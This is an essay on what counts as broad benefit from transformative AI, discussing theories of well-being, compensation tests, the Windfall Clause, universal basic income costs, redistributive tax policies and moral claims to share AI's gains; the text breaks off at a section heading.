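# What counts as broad benefit from transformative AI, and whom it must reach

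## What broad benefit could mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The transition is the period in which it arrives and society reorganises around it. Companies, governments and philosophers often say that the transition should benefit everyone, or at least bring broad benefit, but they do not all mean the same thing. Broad benefit can mean higher world income, free access to an AI system or longer lives, and a person could gain from the first and get nothing from the others.

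The definition goes back to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which adopted it in 2016. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most newcomers thought it meant a much smaller change, like the one people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, on which the change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. Some writers use a lower threshold. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* lists definitions that range upward from the reorganisation of particular industries, and adopts a middle one, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". All of these definitions describe how large a change is, but leave open whether it is good and for whom.

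Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, make a plausible economic case that the gains would not spread by themselves. In their simple model, production needs physical capital, which includes robots and computing hardware, and cognitive work to direct it, which people or AI can supply. As long as AI is a tool that people use, production still needs people, and they keep a substantial share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, human work becomes replaceable, labour's share falls, and income moves to whoever owns the capital and the AI.

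Ownership is much more unequal than the ability to work, since everyone has one brain but a family can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues give 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Inequality in their model therefore rises when income shifts from work to ownership, even if no single kind of asset becomes more concentrated.

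The model leaves markets and people's preferences largely unspecified, and its conclusion depends on machines replacing human work. Where AI assists people instead, some evidence points the other way. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which generative AI helped the weaker participants most, narrowing the gap with the others. According to estimates cited in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), poorer countries may face less automation at first, but they also have less of the infrastructure they would need to gain from AI.

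Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) open *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* by asking to whom the fruits of advanced innovation belong. Besides identifying the recipients, a definite account of broad benefit has to state what they get and what their situation should be compared with.

### What is counted

Income and access to services are mostly means to well-being, though income is the easiest benefit to count and access is not much harder. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, or how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three families.

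Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experience, such as writing a great novel, when the user had actually written nothing. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, and they conclude that something besides experience matters to them.

On a desire theory, a person does well to the extent that their desires come true. The user of the machine wanted to write a novel, did not write one, and is no better off in that respect. Economists adopted this view because pleasure is hard to observe, whereas choices reveal preferences, which can be measured in money. Desires that seem worthless are a problem for the theory. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for another dose every morning.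 Taking the drug would satisfy many desires, but it is hard to see why anyone should start taking it.

According to objective list theories, certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship or autonomy, improve a life and do not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. Critics find this elitist because something could count as good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory in which the listed goods benefit only the people who enjoy or want them.

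Theories of well-being can disagree about whether an AI benefits someone. Suppose a lonely man enjoys talking every evening to an AI companion that he wrongly believes is a human friend. A hedonist would count his pleasure as a benefit. A desire theorist would say that his wish for a human friend remains unfulfilled, and someone whose list of goods includes friendship would conclude much the same. Health and freedom raise similar puzzles, because each can be a means to a good life or a part of one. Since Amartya Sen asked "equality of what?" in 1980, economists and philosophers have argued over whether a theory of justice should compare people's resources, their opportunities or their well-being (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*).

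Welfarism is the view that only the well-being of individuals is good in itself. For a welfarist, knowledge, art and intelligence are valuable only insofar as they make someone's life better. The view is attractive but disputed, and it matters when judging a future with a great deal of intelligence that makes no one better off.

### Who is counted

A beneficiary is any person, group or other being whose gain or loss is included in an account of benefit. An account may include only a company's customers or a country's citizens, or it may include all of humanity. It may also include non-human beings, since most theories of well-being apply to animals and might apply to some AI systems.

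People disagree more about how to count future people than about how to count people in other countries. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people. Parfit stated the negative version, "what is bad must be bad for someone". On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better because it contains more value, regardless of who enjoys it. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up all the well-being there will ever be. Jan Narveson expressed the difference by favouring "making people happy" while remaining neutral about "making happy people".

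Person-affecting views come in wider and narrower forms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the term for a perspective based only on the interests of people who already exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* also includes people who will exist later. In practice the two forms tend to give similar answers, because which child a couple has depends on when they conceive, and almost any large social change alters that. Parfit asked how many people alive today could claim that they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. By the same reasoning, hardly anyone alive a few generations after transformative AI would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the transition will not have made them worse off, however badly it was managed.

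Many philosophers treat that result as a reason to turn to an impersonal view. But one such view, the total view, can rank a huge population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one whose members all do well. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

### Compared with what

A benefit is a gain over some benchmark, the state of affairs with which an outcome is compared. There is more than one way to choose it. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, distinguishes three tests for whether someone is in a harmed state: they are worse off than before, worse off than they would otherwise have been, or simply badly off. A patient with a painful condition from birth has never been better off, so there is no harm by comparison with the past. A professor who loses a few points of a very high IQ seems to have been harmed, yet is not badly off by any fixed standard.

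*More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson 2018) examines probably the most popular account of benefit, on which an event benefits someone if it leaves them better off than they would otherwise have been. This test works well in many cases but goes wrong in some. If one man breaks another's nose with his fist, and would otherwise have hit him with a baseball bat, the test implies that the punch was a benefit. An AI company could argue in the same way that its harmful product was a benefit because a rival would otherwise have released a worse one.

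In debates about AI, one candidate for the benchmark is a human-led transition, which means a transition whose direction people set and AI systems do not. The phrase has three senses:

- **Historical:** a transition that has already happened, such as the industrial revolution, which brought large gains at a real human cost.
- **AI-free:** an imagined future in which nobody builds transformative AI. Bostrom compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with a world that forgoes it, and stresses that this world is not free of risk either, since disease, ageing and other dangers continue.
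- **Human-controlled:** a future in which transformative AI does arrive but people keep control of where it leads.

Each sense suits a different question. History can show how unevenly people have shared gains before. The AI-free future is relevant to whether to build the technology at all, and the human-controlled future is relevant to whether to hand decisions over to it.

Even with the benchmark settled, most large changes help some people and hurt others. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off than the benchmark and none worse off, but few real policies meet that standard. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks therefore proposed a weaker test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* traces the test to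 Kaldor's example, the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. The test did not require anyone to pay the landowners. Kaldor thought that whether they should be compensated was a political question outside the economist's competence.

The test's weak point is that it doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers. If they do, the change is already a Pareto improvement and the test is unnecessary; otherwise, the losers are still worse off. Tibor Scitovsky also showed in 1941 that when the total of one good rises while that of another falls, the test can approve a move from one situation to another and then approve the move back. This problem doesn't arise if there is only one good, such as money, to distribute.

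### Three groups and two futures

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. It has three groups of equal size: people who own AI companies, office workers in the same rich country, and farmers in a poor one. The same people exist in every case. There are two possible futures, the Boom and the Fund, and in both AI systems make most of the large economic decisions. In the Boom, profits rise sharply and office wages fall, while farmers get cheap advice on their crops. In the Fund, growth is slower and all the gains go to the farmers. The figures are yearly incomes per person, in thousands of dollars.

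| | Owners | Office workers | Farmers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 30 | 3 | 31 |
| The Boom | 120 | 24 | 6 | 50 |
| The Fund | 60 | 30 | 12 | 34 |
| AI-free future | 50 | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Human-controlled future | 90 | 40 | 8 | 46 |

The Boom has a higher average than the Fund, 50 against 34, and makes two groups better off than they are today, while the Fund does so for only one. But the worst-off group has 12 in the Fund and 6 in the Boom, and only the Fund is a Pareto improvement on today, because the Boom leaves each office worker 6 poorer. The Boom still passes the compensation test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. An owner could give an office worker 6 and still be 54 better off than today. The Boom also passes the test when the benchmark is the Fund instead of today. Office workers and farmers are each 6 poorer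 in the Boom than in the Fund, but the owners could make up both losses and still be 48 ahead.

If the benchmark is instead the AI-free future, in which the economy declines, all three groups gain from both the Boom and the Fund, so the Boom becomes a Pareto improvement too. Office workers then count as beneficiaries of the Boom even though it leaves them poorer than they are today. Against the human-controlled future, neither is a Pareto improvement, because only the owners gain from the Boom and only the farmers gain from the Fund. A historical benchmark supplies a pattern rather than a set of incomes for these people. If the hardest-hit group in some earlier transition lost a tenth of its income, the Fund does better than that precedent and the Boom does worse, because office workers lose a fifth of theirs.

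The choice of benchmark doesn't change how the two futures rank on the average or on the position of the worst-off group, because both measures depend only on what people end up with. But both are sensitive to what is counted. Suppose that each doubling of income adds the same amount to anyone's well-being, so that an extra thousand dollars means more to a farmer than to an owner. Under the Boom, owners and farmers then gain one doubling each and office workers lose about a third of a doubling, for a total gain of roughly 1.7 doublings. Under the Fund, farmers gain two doublings and nobody loses anything. The Fund therefore has higher average well-being, even though the Boom has higher average income.

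If we leave out the farmers, as a government that counts only its own citizens might, the Fund makes none of the remaining people better off than they are today.

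## A share for everyone exposed to the risk

Leaving the farmers out is harder to defend if the transition could also kill them. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016, heavily revised in 2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a company or government builds a superintelligence that destroys humanity, she dies too, although she took no part in the project and nobody asked her. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a "commensurate portion" of the gains if the project succeeds.

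The conclusion doesn't rest on a complete theory of justice. Bostrom and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence could arrive this century, and ask how that prospect should change the priorities of people who disagree about politics. Someone who gives economic equality weight X in ordinary times should give it a new weight, f_Y(X), in the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring. In the simplest case, f adds the same amount to any X. A libertarian would then still care less about equality than a socialist does, but both would care more than before. They call this a "vector field" approach in the paper's subtitle. In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move.

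The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had an unrelated implication for every ideology, f would be just a lookup table, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. They also leave out advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give two rivals stronger reasons to attack each other, but neither would want a rule that both should attack. Some of the arrows apply only to people who already care a little. The argument about the girl depends on giving fairness some weight, so a ruler who gives it none has no reason to change position.

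### Why the gains should spread

Four features of the transition underlie the paper's view of who should get wealth and power. The girl's case illustrates one of them, risk that falls on outsiders. A chemical plant can take out insurance and compensate its neighbours after a leak, but nobody could compensate anyone after human extinction. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the risk itself, especially where no one could pay for the harm afterwards. They warn that a clumsy version could discourage experiments that are good for society if inventors had to pay for the risks they create but earned nothing for the benefits they spread to others.

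Wealth may also change hands on a large scale. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, in which fewer people own more, from permutation, in which different people become the wealthiest. Income could shift from workers to owners, and whoever built superintelligence first might gain a lead that nobody could close. Rapid change could ruin established firms and enrich lucky gamblers, and automated surveillance could let a regime survive without public support. They think extreme versions of these changes are more likely than in ordinary times, though they don't predict any of them. A poor person might welcome permutation, since a lottery that reassigned everyone's wealth at random would raise her expected income. But people who want to help the poor generally want to narrow the gap between rich and poor, which wouldn't change if a few poor people swapped places with rich ones.

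Nobody yet knows who will win, so the possible winners have a reason to insure one another. Suppose two countries will end up with 90 and 10 units of wealth, and each has an even chance of being the rich one. If an extra unit matters more to a poor country than to a rich one, both do better by agreeing in advance to take 50 each. The idea extends John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. The same reasoning applies to power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

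Finally, abundance would make generosity easier. If a state grew so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, raising its giving from nothing to 0.1% would matter far more than raising it from 1% to 10%. The same is true of any resource-satiable value, one that a small, fixed amount of resources can almost fully satisfy. In such a world, Bostrom and colleagues think it is more important to prevent generosity from falling to zero than to raise its average level. They call this goal epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small positive number. People who are unsure which moral claims are true have a further reason to support it, because honouring a doubtful claim would take only a tiny share of resources.

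The paper derives three requirements from these features, alongside others that concern digital minds:

- **Universal benefit:** everyone alive at the transition, and anyone else it could harm, gets some share of the gains.
- **Epsilon-magnanimity:** a wide range of resource-satiable values, which may include a basic income for every person, receive what they need once a minute fraction of total resources would pay for it.
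- **Continuity:** institutions stay stable enough for people to keep the bargains they made before anyone knew who would win, and concentration and permutation stay no larger than necessary.

The girl's claim depends mainly on the risk, because the other arguments help her less. Continuity mostly protects people who already have something to lose. Mutual insurance suits parties that might win, and a village in Azerbaijan, with almost no chance of building superintelligence, has little to offer in exchange. The veil of ignorance is also thinner than it was in 2018, because the likely winners are easier to guess. According to 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), a Chinese survey of schemes for sharing the gains from AI, the United States now has most of the world's most valuable AI companies and chip suppliers. Abundance makes it cheaper to help her, but doesn't create a duty to do so.

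### What a basic income for everyone would cost

Bostrom and colleagues show how cheap generosity could become by imagining a world economy so large that 5% of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. Paying the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would take $304 trillion a year, which is 5% of about $6,100 trillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates and $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The economy would therefore have to grow to between 48 and 75 times its 2017 size, which Bostrom and colleagues round to 50 to 75.

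The sum looks much the same today. *The intelligence dividend*, a proposal for sharing the profits of AI companies, puts 0.25% of world output at about $275 billion, which implies total output of roughly $110 trillion. World population is now about 8.3 billion. Because US prices have risen by about a third since 2017, the table also includes an income of $53,000, which buys roughly what $40,000 did then.

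| | 2017–18 figures | Today, $40,000 each | Today, $53,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.6 billion | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Yearly cost | $304 trillion | $332 trillion | $440 trillion |
| Output of which this is 5% | $6.1 quadrillion | $6.6 quadrillion | $8.8 quadrillion |
| Actual world output, at market rates | $81 trillion | $110 trillion | $110 trillion |
| Growth needed | 75 times | 60 times | 80 times |

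After adjusting for inflation, nearly a decade of ordinary growth has barely brought the target closer. The world economy would still have to double about six times to reach it. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues expect advanced AI to greatly speed up growth. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that an economy of emulated human brains could double every year or even every month. At those rates, six doublings would take between six months and six years.

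So 5% would pay for this income only if economic growth becomes explosive. 5% of today's world output, shared equally, would give each person about $660 a year. An office worker in a rich country would hardly notice it, but it would raise the income of a farmer living on $3,000 a year by more than a fifth.

### Survivors, amounts and consent

The payment is meant to compensate for a risk of death, but only survivors receive it. A defender can answer that the compensation is for the gamble, which the girl could judge before knowing the outcome. On a simple calculation that counts death as zero, a 10% risk is worth taking if life after a successful transition is at least 11% better than the life she would otherwise have had, because 90% of 1.11 is about 1. At a 50% risk, life would have to be at least twice as good.

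That answer is reasonable for small risks. For large ones, perhaps no sum of money is enough, because each extra dollar adds less to a life than the one before, though a much longer life might make up the difference. A better answer is to start paying before the danger arrives, so that everyone exposed to it receives something whatever happens later. Bostrom and colleagues' Risk Compensation Principle allows for this, but they describe the girl's share as coming only if things go well.

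"Some share" also sets no amount, so a dollar a year would satisfy the wording. The paper's stronger phrases imply a larger amount, because they say a person's portion should be commensurate and the guaranteed floor should be significantly above zero. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary, takes universal benefit to mean that everyone gets a proportional share.

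A floor is very different from a proportional share. In an economy of $6.1 quadrillion, output per person averages $800,000, so someone living on $40,000 has a twentieth of the average. The farmers in the earlier example have about a tenth of the average in their economy. Everyone could be comfortable while a few people owned nearly everything. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a future in which the poor live like kings but a small number of immortal trillionaires control most of the resources in reach, and suggests that this "may feel weird and bad". Bostrom and colleagues could fairly reply that ideologies disagree about the right amount, and that they set out to give only a direction. But then we can't use universal benefit to judge whether a particular offer is enough. If the payment is for risk, it should at least grow with the risk.

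Compensation is also not the same as consent. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head has wronged her, even if he gives her a million dollars when the gun doesn't fire. The best reply is that unanimous consent is impossible for decisions that affect the whole world, because it would give each of eight billion people a veto. A decision not to build AI also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients it might have cured. Societies usually handle such conflicts through political decisions that people accept as legitimate even when they lose. But that is a reason to give the girl's community a say in the decision, which money can't replace.

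Bostrom and colleagues discuss consent separately, as one of several principles that advanced AI could undermine. They imagine a "super-persuader", a system able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Agreement would then prove little, and they suggest it might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or if an AI guardian approved the transaction. Universal benefit is best read as a condition that a transition should meet if it goes ahead, which leaves open whether it may go ahead at all.

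Even people who accept the condition may not act on it later. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* raises the concern that the powerful will have less incentive to care about other people once AI replaces those people's labour. A promise to share is therefore worth more if it is made early and others can enforce it.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out a promise of this kind, in which an AI company would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. The paper treats a profit above 1% of world output as a windfall. Its illustrative donation rates work like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket.

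| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

When they wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm in the world with profits above the lowest bracket. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

In the main example in "The Windfall Clause", a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is projected to be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion. That would be an enormous donation, but divided among the roughly ten billion people likely to be alive by then, it comes to about $49 each.

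The Clause is good protection against one company capturing the economy but much weaker protection against ten companies doing so, because its brackets apply to each company separately. Under those brackets, a single signatory would have to earn profits of about 16% of world output to owe 5% of world output, the amount in the basic income example. Ten signatories splitting the same profits equally would owe only about 1.4% of world output between them.

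O'Keefe and colleagues give companies several reasons to sign, including public goodwill, easier recruitment of idealistic engineers and a lower risk of punitive taxes or expropriation. Signing also looked cheap. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, supposed that a firm had a 1% chance of earning windfall profits and put the expected cost at about $650 million. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave roughly $410 million on the same scale. The low expected cost matters in American law because courts judge a board's decision by what the board could foresee, not by how it turned out. But at a 10% chance, the expected cost is ten times as high, so the companies most likely to owe money have the most reason not to sign.

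An alternative is to tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that this might be better overall, but a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority. The Clause could also send money abroad, whereas governments spend most of their revenue on their own citizens. That difference could determine whether the girl in Azerbaijan gets anything. O'Keefe and colleagues are less confident that the Clause would prevent evasion, because careful drafting can close loopholes but can't do much to stop a company from deliberately breaking the agreement.

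In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova now calls the original Clause "likely insufficient". Companies can put off reaching the threshold indefinitely by shifting, hiding or reinvesting profits, and much of the gain might go to chipmakers, cloud providers or firms that use AI, which may not have signed it. Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, named after one of the distribution schemes that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched in an appendix. In an early description, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, envisioned a fund in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* estimated that a first prototype would take a year and a more sophisticated version more than five years.

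So far the Trust has worked on policy rather than paying anyone an income. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for the economic effects of AI. Its public work includes a collection of policy proposals, which the Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents, and a workshop in Washington in July 2026. At the workshop, 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations worked through two economic scenarios, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*.

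Yelizarova still wants a global dividend and suggests starting with the poorest communities, before there is enough money to cover everyone. That would partly meet the objection about survivors. Two existing schemes show why the legal form matters. Alaska usually pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement. Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse is a warning. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs.

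Recent proposals try to avoid the Clause's dependence on distant profits. *The intelligence dividend* combines a small charge on data centres' electricity use, payable now, with a share of company profits that starts when profits reach 0.25% of world output and rises to 25% above 1% of world output. Other schemes take shares in the companies. 凤凰网 reports that in October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced that it would put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund if shareholders approved. The public would benefit from the fund, but the company would own it outright.

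Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far larger scheme in June 2026. Big AI companies would hand half their shares to a national fund. Cameron (2026), a critic of the idea, puts that stake at $7 trillion in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American. According to Prospect, American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, about 34 times as much. Split among everyone in the world, the fund's payout would come to $42 a person, but the bill pays only Americans, so the girl would get nothing.

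### Who gains from each policy

Growiec and colleagues compare such policies in their September 2026 model, summarised as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where Y is output, K is physical capital, and G combines the cognitive work of people (H) with that of AI. They assume that AI grows faster than human work, that investment in capital keeps pace with output, and that ownership of each kind of asset stays as unequal as it is now unless policy changes it. They also assume that AI does not take over. If it did, they write, "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant".

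What happens next depends on how much AI can do without people:

- **AI remains a tool.** Inequality rises for a while as the owners of AI profit, then falls back because human work is still the bottleneck.
- **AI automates some essential tasks.** People move to the tasks that machines can't do, where their work is scarce and pays well. Anyone still competing with a machine earns no more than the machine costs. Inequality may stay high for longer, but it eventually declines here too.
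- **AI automates every essential task.** Physical capital becomes the bottleneck, because software copies itself cheaply onto any available chip while someone or something has to build the chip. Capital's share of income approaches 100%, and the shares of human work and AI software both approach zero.

The predicted decline in AI software's share of income explains why some taxes do better than others in the model. A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax after the units of text they process, can raise useful money at first. But AI software becomes abundant and earns a shrinking share of income, whereas computers and robots stay scarce, so a tax on them holds up better. The table shows the long-run results when the government pays out the revenue equally as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.

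| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income | Who gains in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower | People with little capital, who become owners |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Unchanged | Lower | People with little capital, through payments |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Unchanged | Lower | The same people, through payments |
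| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Somewhat lower | The same people, but less reliably |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower | The same people, but by less |
| Tax on AI use | Unchanged | Unchanged | Nobody much, once software's share has shrunk |

The results point in the same direction under partial and full automation, but they matter far more under full automation, when capital earns nearly everything. Suppose the government taxes capital income at 50% and pays the revenue out equally. A person who owns nothing then receives half the average income, while someone with ten times the average capital receives five and a half times the average income. But the tax has to keep working every year, and owners have a strong incentive to move their capital abroad or lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their profits. Partly for this reason, Growiec and colleagues prefer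 universal basic capital, which gives each person a stake that grows with the economy. They insist that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, a ban that would prevent a repeat of the Russian vouchers.

They also treat a basic income, without the tax that pays for it, as having no effect on inequality, because an equal payment leaves the dollar differences between incomes unchanged. That conclusion depends heavily on how inequality is measured. Adding $10,000 to incomes of $60,000 and $3,000 cuts the ratio between them from 20 to about 5, and it makes a larger difference to the person on $3,000. A policy can also narrow the gaps while leaving everyone poor. The model ranks policies by inequality and gives no figures for what anyone would receive, so we can't use it to judge whether a policy would provide an adequate income floor.

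Korinek and Lockwood (2026) put more weight on timing, arguing that today's main taxes could lose their usefulness one after another. As wages shrink, governments could shift from taxing labour to taxing consumption, but they would have to tax capital directly once AI systems absorb enough of the economy's output. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, compares 24 policies using an automated evaluation with several AI agents. It recommends a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. This would concentrate money on the poor but wouldn't make them part-owners, as universal basic capital would.

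Most of these policies assume that the government has something to tax. In a country behind the technological frontier, foreigners may own much of the capital and AI, and the income then leaves the country. Growiec and colleagues point out that this could reduce inequality among residents, because fewer of them get rich, even as their total income drops. In their model, domestic inequality is the same whether the money goes to foreign shareholders or to autonomous AI systems. Azerbaijan could therefore look more equal while the girl received none of the gains. They cite a proposal by Garman to base each company's contribution to a public capital fund on its sales in the country. That would give Azerbaijan a claim even if every data centre were abroad, but the size of the claim would be limited by how much its people spent.

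## A moral claim to benefit held by everyone

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save lives in births that often killed the mother or child. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it in medical bags and under surgical drapes. Other practitioners learned of such a device only after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn invented one independently and demonstrated it in public in 1723. Within a decade forceps were becoming standard.

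Volvo did the opposite with the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959. Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it without paying royalties. The belt halved the rate of injury in accidents and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third, and estimates suggest it has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

In a July 2026 paper, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use these two inventions to introduce what they call the Central Claim, that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. The girl in Azerbaijan had a claim to a share because superintelligence might kill her, but under the Central Claim she would have one even if superintelligence were perfectly safe. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention compensation for risk only in a list of further arguments that they do not develop.

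### What the claim covers

An advanced technology, in their sense, profoundly affects many parts of life and could create enormous value if people distribute and use it well. Electricity and the steam engine qualify. Advanced AI probably will too, but if it doesn't, the claim may not apply to it. The claim is also easier to defend for AI as a whole than for each product, since a drug an AI system discovers for a rare disease will help only a few people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), the AI researcher Susan Craw made a similar point about an earlier pledge, which she took to be about AI technologies in the plural.

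Material benefit means goods or services that a person is in a position to enjoy, not merely an opportunity to obtain them. A free AI tutor is at most an opportunity for a child whose village has no Internet connection, and about two billion people still lack Internet access. AI could also benefit the child indirectly, through a better-run clinic, or through money from a scheme such as the Windfall Trust. Volvo's open seat belt patent gave other carmakers an opportunity, but drivers benefited only because manufacturers fitted the belts and people wore them. By Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's own standard, giving an invention away is sometimes not enough to benefit people.

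The Central Claim doesn't include a right to a say in governing the technology, or a right to protection from its risks. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think both probably matter, but treat them as separate questions. A company could therefore fully satisfy the claim while making every important decision itself.

Both authors work at Google DeepMind, though a disclaimer states that their views are not necessarily the company's. Gabriel is a political philosopher who taught at Oxford and worked in international development until a friend suggested in 2017 that he apply to DeepMind, according to Baird (2026), in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* quotes DeepMind's mission, to "ensure AI benefits everyone", and the first principle of OpenAI's charter, "broadly distributed benefits". A company can rewrite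 its mission, but if the Central Claim is true, it has an obligation whatever its mission is, so the paper is hardly convenient for the authors' employer. However, the paper specifies no amount or deadline, which makes the obligation easier to accept.

The case for the claim consists of five arguments.

| Argument | Who has a claim | When the claim runs out | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People who lack basic necessities | When they have them | States first, then others able to help |
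| Beneficence | Anyone others could help greatly at a minor cost | When helping costs too much for the good it does | Anyone able to help in this way |
| Circumstances of birth | People whose birthplace gives them worse prospects | When birthplace no longer matters | States, and on some views companies and individuals |
| Shared knowledge | Contributors to knowledge, which may mean everyone | When contributors have had a fair return | People who build on that knowledge |
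| Global economic institutions | Participants in an unjust world economy | When that economy is just | Rich states and those who profit, then others able to help |

### Human rights

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision because they thought countries needed access to science in order to develop. René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the Declaration, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind.

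Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the article but don't defend everything that now counts as a right under international law, such as paid holidays. They begin with the few things that a minimally decent life requires, including food, shelter, health care and schooling. Everyone has a right to these things. When a technology is the only way to provide them, or the best way available, people who lack them have a claim to that technology. During an epidemic, for example, the need for a drug can override its owner's right to decide who gets it.

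The moral claim depends heavily on whether AI has to be the only way to help people or just the best one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that most present uses of AI fail the stricter test, although AI may already help to forecast extreme weather. They offer the mobile phone as a precedent for meeting the looser test. In poor countries, phones have helped people to earn a living, learn and get help in emergencies, without the conditions that donors attach to aid or the decades that institutional reform can take. The comparison with government aid is fair, but it isn't evidence that a hungry family would do better with an AI system than with cash, which can also be given without conditions.

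A company that controls a very useful technology could have human rights duties, even if it thinks human rights are the business of governments. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh support this with two theories of who owes what. In the first, the duty falls on a person's own state, but passes to wealthier countries or other capable parties if that state fails. In the second, everyone has the duty from the start, with some freedom in how to carry it out. Each party should do its fair share, and perhaps more when others do nothing. Under either theory, the company would acquire more duties as governments did less. Companies may find that unfair, but people who need medicine can hardly wait for the work to be divided more fairly.

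The argument supports no further claims once everyone's rights are secure, as its authors concede. What those rights require can increase, because what counts as a decent life depends on the period. If AI makes much better medicine easy to provide, the right to health may come to include it. But in a world where every person received $40,000 a year and could buy what they needed with it, nobody would have a claim to more under this argument.

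### Beneficence

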